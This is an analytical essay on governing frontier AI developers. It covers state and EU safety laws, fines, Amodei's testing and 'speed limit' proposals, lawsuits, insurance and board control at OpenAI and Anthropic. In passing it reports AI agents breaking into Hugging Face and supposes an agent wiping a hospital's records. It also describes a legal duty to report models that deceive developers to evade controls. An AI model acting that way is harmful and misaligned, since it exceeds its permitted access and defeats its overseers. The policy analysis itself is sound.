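| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
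| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement so far | An investigation and a lawsuit against OpenAI by the enforcer, not clearly under SB 53 | None possible yet | None possible yet | Power to fine began in August 2026 |

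### What a fine costs Anthropic

Anthropic now takes in about $185 million a day. A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can demand for later violations equals 23 minutes. The European maximum is 3% of annual turnover, which at $68 billion a year would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The actual maximum would be lower for now, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, when Anthropic was much smaller.

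Suppose a safety test would delay a launch by a week and cost Anthropic 5% of that week's revenue, or $65 million, and that refusing would do it no other damage, so that R is zero in the condition C < pS + R. Under a $1 million maximum penalty, the company would save $64 million by skipping the test even if it were certain to be punished. An attorney general would need to prove 65 separate violations for the penalties to match the cost of the test, and SB 53 does not define how to count violations. Under the European maximum, the company would do better to run the test if the chance of punishment exceeded about 3%.

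Yet even a $2 billion fine can be too small. If a two-month delay would cost the company a fifth of its revenue for that period, C is about $2.2 billion, which is more than the fine even if punishment is certain. A fine can make a company run a test, but it may not make the company give up its lead in the market. To do that, a government needs to issue an order.

The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model. SB 53 grants no such power, but it leaves other legal duties in place. California's unfair-competition law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and a judge could probably use it to order a company to follow its framework, although no court has settled the point. If the company disobeys the order, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose penalties that grow until it complies.

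Even a law with small fines has some weight if companies need access to the market it covers. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A company that sells nationwide is unlikely to build a less careful model for Texas, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have effectively become a national standard. SB 53 does not allow California to bar a company from the state, however, so this pressure depends on companies being unable to give up their sales there.

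Disclosure also adds to R. The fine for lying about a safety test may be trivial, but customers, employees and shareholders would hear about a court's finding that the company lied. Even the investigation can force the release of documents the company would rather keep private.

### Enforcement so far

In August 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California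 Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

In the suit, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Deceptive safety claims could violate SB 53, but states sued companies for deception long before that law existed, and the public nuisance doctrine is centuries older than the law. The lawsuit is therefore good evidence that a state will confront one of the largest developers, but much weaker evidence that SB 53 made this possible.

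SB 53 may not help much in a case like this one. It requires a company to report an incident if someone is injured or killed because thieves accessed a model's weights or the company lost control of a model, or if a catastrophic risk materializes. The company must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that greatly increases the danger. The law would probably not require a report of a break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

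A company's duty to comply with its own framework could matter more. Previously, commentators could only debate whether OpenAI had halted work on its Astra model as its Preparedness Framework required. If the company relies on that document to satisfy SB 53, the Attorney General can now take the question to court. But companies decide what goes into the binding document. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and says that much of it reflects what the company has done for years.

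SB 53, then, mostly requires Anthropic to do things it would have done anyway. The law may have changed more at companies that had published less. One reason the legislature gave for acting was that some developers' reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. The law also makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework quietly, because the company must explain the change publicly.

### Amodei's aviation model

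Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had supported laws of this modest kind. He thought nobody knew enough about the dangers in 2023 and 2024 to write detailed rules, so the law should first make companies disclose what they were seeing. By June 2026 he had concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, and he expected biological dangers to follow. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating the most capable models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous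 AI* (2026) notes that he wanted President Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial stake in the company would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue, which would close much of the gap between eight minutes and 11 days.

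The framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Under the enforcement options Anthropic describes, a company could generally release a model without prior approval, and the agency would step in if it found a violation. Violations would include missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding that the company's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, forbid further releases until it fixed the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

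Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy and have no right to act on its own view of the danger. It could then have a model stopped only after the company's own assessment or an outside evaluator had found it dangerous, and the system would depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators. The limits are meant to keep a government from blocking models to punish a company it dislikes. But if legislators adopted all of them, the law would work more like a product recall than a pilot's licence or an aircraft certificate.

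### The five principles of November

In November, Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for legislation on frontier AI. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the principles.

1. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. An unreleased model can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and someone can steal it.
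2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks, and check that the safety measures operate as the company describes.
4. A speed limit would require a company to wait before it uses a much more capable new model to develop the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement.
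5. An agency would pace the frontier by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching progress in safety and security. In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for research into capabilities, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Parekh fairly describes the second and fifth principles together as "something close to a license to train". The June proposal concerned what companies sell, but the November proposal would let an agency stop a company from building a model, even one it never meant to sell. The November proposal therefore comes closest to what the fourth premise requires.

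The speed limit is the newest idea. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. If a new generation of models takes 180 days to develop, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait lengthens it by half. If AI researchers cut the development time to 30 days, the same 90-day wait makes the cycle four times as long. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when progress is fastest. These figures are upper limits, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. An agency would also have to decide when a new model is "much more capable", and companies would have a strong incentive to release improvements in small steps.

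On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. According to Parekh, it gave government no role and proposed no enforcement. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to go further, but he considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

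### Objections

Critics of regulation doubt that legislatures can keep up with AI. Amodei, who wants regulation, also considers them slow, and he thought the policies of June 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. The timetable in Illinois partly supports him. The state passed its law in mid-2026, but the first audit duties begin in January 2028, and at the present pace the companies will have released several generations of models by then. OpenAI, by contrast, paused its training within weeks of an accident.

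But legislatures can act faster than their reputation suggests. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, and two other states had passed similar laws by the following July. A legislature can also pass a single law creating an agency with the power to act quickly, though Congress has not done so. Slowness is a much stronger objection to relying on Congress than to relying on the states, and only Congress can create the kind of national agency Amodei describes.

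Rules can also become outdated quickly. Drawing on his own company's experience, Amodei warns that a company committed to a fixed list of precautions may spend 95% of its effort on requirements that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the largest dangers. A company can revise its policy in a week, but a statute is much harder to change. This was one reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Measures of computing power also become outdated, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

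SB 53 reduces the problem of outdated rules in two ways. The state's Department of Technology has to review the main definitions every year from 2027, and each company can update its own framework as it learns more. But a company that can update its framework can drop a rule that is merely expensive as easily as one that is obsolete. A law can leave the details to a company, which may abuse the freedom, or to an agency, which may know too little. Embedded evaluators would help the agency by giving it people who see what the company sees. I have found no third way to keep rules current in the proposals so far.

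Large companies may even welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its present pace, but 4% of the revenue of a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold. The current laws largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies from the costly duties. Licensing would be more dangerous to competition, since a newcomer could run out of money while waiting for approval.

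Who is proposing the rules adds to the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead when he proposed a slowdown. A general slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead. Capability thresholds would work against the leading company, at least at first, because it would reach each threshold and have to satisfy the agency before its competitors did. Karpf's objection is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but it does not show that the law would be bad.

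The last objection is that strict rules will drive development abroad. This objection is weak against rules about what companies sell. SB 53 and the AI Act apply to companies that serve customers in California or Europe, wherever their engineers work, so moving the laboratory achieves little unless the company also gives up those customers. PPC Land linked Anthropic's decision to sign the European code to its wish to keep access to that market. The largest developers have also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, which they cannot move.

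Rules about training are easier to escape, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. They also do nothing to slow a foreign rival that doesn't need American or European customers. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to four generations of models. Amodei argues that the United States can protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That is convincing for a single pause or a week of testing, but a waiting period for every new generation would require either very effective export controls or China slowing down as well.

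## The case for making companies pay for harm

Courts can already order an AI company to pay the people it has harmed, without waiting for Congress or a new agency. Supporters of liability expect a company that has to pay for damage to look for ways to prevent it. If a filter costs $10 million and would save the company $30 million in damages, the company will install it even if no official has thought of requiring it. Legislators set a maximum for a statutory fine, but damages grow with the harm, so a more dangerous product means a larger S in the condition C < pS + R.

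Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, has made the fullest case for this approach. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability's key advantage is that it deals directly with the core problem, the risks developers create for other people. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought that tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. Much of this disagreement is about who knows which safeguards are needed. A regulator has to know this in advance. Under liability, the company, which knows the most, chooses the precautions, and a court only has to work out afterwards what went wrong. The drawback is that somebody usually has to be hurt before a court can act.

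### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose an AI agent repairing a customer's software breaks into a hospital's network and wipes its records. The hospital might sue the developer under any of three rules.

Under negligence, an injured party has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused a loss as a result. Nobody has settled what a reasonable AI developer does. Judges may measure developers against the companies' own safety frameworks, and a developer that skipped one of its own tests would have trouble defending itself. Courts also ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI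 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to use in seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families say that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

Under product liability, the hospital has to prove that the agent was defective, for instance because it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, but it does not have to prove carelessness. This rule covers only products, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida ruled in a case against Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, that the app was a product so far as the claims arose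 from defects in its design and not from "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Under that reasoning, it is easier to sue over a missing age check than over bad advice.

Under the third rule, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the claimant has the least to prove. People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way. The hospital would then have to prove only that the agent caused the damage. Weil accepts that American law does not generally do this now. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* names the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as the two main shortcomings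 of current law.

All three rules require proof of causation, and the records that would show what the agent did are on the developer's computers.

### Discovery

A claimant gets those records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can hurt even a company that wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that a defendant with good legal arguments may still have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before trial, and may settle because it cannot predict what a jury would do.

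The copyright suits against OpenAI show how far courts can go in forcing disclosure. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company's own lawyers to share internal communications, which are normally among a company's best-protected documents. But a judge largely rejected a later series of requests from authors and publishers, according to the same docket, Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*.

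Discovery therefore raises p, the chance of punishment, and it can raise R if the documents become public. They often stay private, because judges let companies keep trade secrets confidential and a settlement may end the case before trial. Discovery can also discourage safety research. A test that finds a danger is evidence that the company knew about it, so a cautious lawyer may advise against running the test or writing down the result. Laws that require testing, such as the EU's AI Act, make that advice harder to follow.

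### The suits over chatbots

Megan Garcia brought the Florida case in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In November 2025, six months after the judge let the case go ahead, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and was also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ban was costly because it removed the app's main attraction for a whole group of users. The lawsuit probably contributed to the ban, but the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025. Character.AI is also a small company that a few large verdicts could put out of business, unlike OpenAI.

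Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They argued that the company could already detect dangerous conversations and blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to cut off conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). On the day they filed, OpenAI promised parental controls in a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and it launched them on 29 September. The timing suggests that the suit at least made OpenAI act sooner. But the company also faced other pressure in those five weeks, including a Senate hearing at which Adam's father testified and a letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its restructuring.

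The controls cost OpenAI little, and they protect only children whose parents know there is a reason to use them. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, about seven months after the controls launched. His family has also sued OpenAI, and his father said they had felt he was "totally safe" using ChatGPT, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

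A court in San Francisco is handling these cases together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported 12 cases in February 2026, and by December there were 33. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families will lose the product-liability claims and have to prove negligence.

State attorneys general can win on their main claim against OpenAI without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. To win on that point, a state only has to show that the company misled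 the public. The October suits also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That brings them closer than the families' cases to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most. It is too early to credit the states with any change at OpenAI.

### Meta's $17 billion settlement

The best evidence that lawsuits can change a very large technology company is the states' case against Meta over social media. State attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children and of lying about the risks. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's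 *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

Only $12 billion of Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is certain. Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The payments are spread over ten years, so the guaranteed part averages $1.2 billion a year. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions, and Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) describes the sum as a modest cost for a company of Meta's size.

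The changes to the product matter more. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers and stop sending them notifications during school hours. It has a year to build a system that tells children, teenagers and adults apart. The judge entered the agreement as a court judgment on the day it arrived, so Meta cannot drop these terms as it could a promise.

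Meta probably would not have agreed to the settlement without the lawsuits, because the new limits restrict the attention it sells to advertisers. At the trial, the states accused the head of Instagram of publicly praising a feature that nudged children to close the app, although few teenagers used it (WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Meta had joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling a school district's case in May, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026), and in early August a New Mexico court had ordered it to pay $567 million towards repairing harm to young people. California legislators were also considering new rules, so the pressure did not come only from the courts. Still, Zweifel-Keegan's *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* notes that the settlement brought in protections that lawmakers had "long sought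 but could not require".

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and the states, will be able to check some of this. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data and can report concerns directly to the states. Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations do not otherwise bind it. The public will probably not see the auditor's reports.

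The settlement also includes an unusual condition tied to Meta's rivals. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound to similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am. A settlement with an AI company could, for example, require longer safety tests once its competitors have to run them too. But the judge doubted that the condition would ever be met, since the other companies were not part of the case (Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*).

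An AI company might not face the same pressure. Meta's opponents could cite many similar injuries from more than a decade, and they still needed almost three years to get from filing to settlement. Several generations of AI models can be released in that time. And no one can bring a case over a danger that has not yet injured anyone.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can make a company pay now for accidents it may cause later. An insurer that expects to pay for those accidents can inspect the company, charge it more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. An AI insurer could likewise require outside testing, or a limit on what agents may do unsupervised, before it covers a model.

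Insurers cannot yet do this for the largest developers. They have few past losses to estimate the risk from, and they fear enormous claims, according to the economics website EconoFact. Some have excluded certain AI incidents from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. But many ordinary business and cyber policies still cover AI-related losses, and an exclusion is hard to apply when nobody can prove whether an attacker used AI.

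In October 2025 Semafor relayed a report that OpenAI had as much as $300 million in insurance for AI risks, although accounts of the figure differed. OpenAI now takes in about that much revenue every two days. Anthropic had to pay part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors from its own funds. Losing insurance is a serious threat to a small firm that could not survive a large claim, but a company with OpenAI's revenue can do without the policy and so does not have to accept the insurer's conditions.

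### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because the company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that halved that chance would reduce the expected damage by $50 billion, but it would reduce the company's expected payments by at most $5 billion. If the precaution cost $20 billion, the company's shareholders would be better off without it.

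Even this example overstates how much victims could collect. Most of a company's market value reflects expected future profits, which would vanish after such a disaster, and victims would have to share what remained with lenders and suppliers. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of damages would not deter the company's leaders any more than their own fear of death already does.

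Weil proposes two remedies besides strict liability. One is compulsory insurance, with the required amount rising as models acquire more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Even rich companies would then need an insurer, and they could not sell a model that nobody would insure. But insurers have limited funds too. If the government demanded $100 billion of cover in a market that has offered OpenAI perhaps $300 million, the requirement would amount to a ban. American nuclear operators partly solve this problem by pooling funds. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys its own policy, and all of them contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any reactor, which gives them a financial reason to care about one another's safety. However, the arrangement provides roughly $16 billion, and the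 Act caps the industry's liability at that level.

The other remedy is to make companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the observation that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that reveal such a risk. In simplified form, the extra award would be

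extra damages = (chance of the disaster × its cost) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, which is $1 billion on average. It also carries a 1-in-50 chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage. If the smaller accident happens, the court adds $50 billion to the damages the company owes. Before the release, the company therefore faces a 1-in-50 chance of paying an extra $50 billion, which is also $1 billion on average, the same as the expected harm from the disaster. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that award.

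An award of that size would be 500 times the victim's loss. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional, and nine times the loss here is $900 million. The award also depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives $500 billion, and AI risk experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten.

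Companies might also learn to avoid small accidents without becoming less likely to cause a large one. They could train their agents out of the particular behaviour that leads to lawsuits without fixing the underlying fault, which would remove the warning that small accidents provide. Weil concedes this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making the extra damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of the small accident is correlated with the risk of a catastrophe, so that a company pays most for the kind of accident it can prevent only by making a catastrophe less likely too. That is sound in principle, but a jury would have to judge how the inner workings of a model connect a minor failure to a disaster that has never occurred, and the researchers who build the models cannot yet do that reliably. The remedy also works only if a smaller accident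 happens first and a victim is willing to sue.

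## The case for changing who controls the company

A company's directors can stop a dangerous release before it hurts anyone, and they can dismiss the chief executive who wanted it. People who favour changing who controls the company think its real goals are those of whoever appoints its directors. They conclude that outsiders who care about safety should seek control rights, meaning legal powers to appoint or remove directors, block decisions or change the company's charter.

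Changing who controls the company suits decisions that nobody foresaw, where outsiders need the company's leaders to believe in the safety goals and not just comply with them. In the condition C < pS + R, control rights don't change the penalty (S) or the chance of punishment (p), but they change who weighs these against the cost (C). A board that cares about safety for its own sake may accept a cost too high for any fine to justify. But people with such views first have to get onto the board, and then keep their seats after their decisions lose the company money.

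### Votes, purposes and trusts

In an ordinary company each share carries one vote, so whoever puts up most of the money chooses the directors. Founders who want to raise money without losing control often create a second class of shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder keeps 10 million shares with ten votes each and investors buy 90 million shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

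A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in the article that Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors could not have refused without breaching their duty to shareholders, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

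The law lets directors put safety ahead of profit but hardly obliges them to. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a court will accept any balance between the two that informed and disinterested directors choose, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over that balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

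The purpose may also be so broad that it rules out very little. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress under five headings. Two concern safety, and the others cover democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits. A director who wanted to release a model early could cite the medical research it would speed up.

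Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School and two colleagues have studied how directors use this kind of freedom. Many American states let directors consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a company. The researchers looked at more than a hundred sales to private-equity firms under such laws and found that directors had bargained for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but had obtained very little protection for anyone else. Because shareholders had chosen those directors, the finding is also a reason to change who chooses them.

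A founder can do that by giving the power of appointment to a charity or trust with no claim on the profits. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, calls the designs that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted "aligned structuring" and contrasts them with the usual start-up arrangement, in which investors get board seats and vetoes in return for their money.

A company's owner can still get around the people appointed to protect its mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and the next year Unilever got around the decision by selling the Israeli business to a local company. Investors may conclude instead that people appointed to protect a mission will pursue their own causes at shareholders' expense.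 By 2026 the dispute was well enough known that a paper on AI companies was titled *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

### OpenAI before and after its restructuring

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It controlled the business, and investors had no vote on its members. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

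The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it did not control what the company needed to keep operating. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied the computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of the company but lost most of its employees.

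The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often suppose. An independent review concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The directors also gave staff and investors very little explanation, and a board that could point to an alarming test result might find more support. The board's powers still had some effect, since Altman returned without his board seat and had to accept the review.

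The nonprofit's legal position mattered more a year later. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. But a charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, can go to court to enforce this. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The business became a public benefit corporation that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it.

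The two states attached conditions before they agreed not to object. The most important were these.

- The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds.
- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
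- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.

This is among the clearest cases of outsiders changing one of the largest developers against its wishes. OpenAI had announced the opposite plan, which its investors had good reason to prefer. The foundation's control has lasted more than a year.

It is less certain that the foundation will ever use its powers against the company's management. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a professor of nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are in a better position to object. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board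 in September 2026, a month before the states' deadline, and attends the company's board without a vote. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. To stop a release, the safety committee would have to overrule him, probably using information from his own staff.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, tried to enforce its original purpose himself. His federal lawsuit of August 2024 accused OpenAI's leaders of exploiting a charity for private profit. In February 2025 he also led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, which the board rejected, and in March a judge declined to block the restructuring while the case continued. The suit has not undone the restructuring, and in November 2026 the foundation still controlled the company on terms the attorneys general had negotiated. American law leaves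 the policing of charities mainly to attorneys general, and a donor who sues must first show that he has the right to. Musk also had to overcome the suspicion that he wanted to hold back a competitor.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust before it had much to lose, without any official requiring it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes how the Trust now shares control with the founders. The Trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and lets them elect the other three directors. Neither share carries any claim on the profits. The founders needed extra votes because they own little of the company.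 Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | One of the four seats needs further approval, and the Trust cannot manage the company or set its strategy |
| The seven founders | Elect three directors and decide general shareholder votes | They cannot choose a majority of the board on their own |
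| Employees | Vote on a few matters through a special class of shares | They have no vote on ordinary business through these shares |
| Public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9% of general votes with other holders of ordinary shares | They cannot win a vote that the founders oppose |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Share in the profits, and sell their shares to buyers who then normally get votes | They have no vote on general matters |

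The Trust is not the final authority, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, as its designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new documents as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and on this reading Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the Trust by voting. The Trust could then restrain the founders only when their employees disagreed with them.

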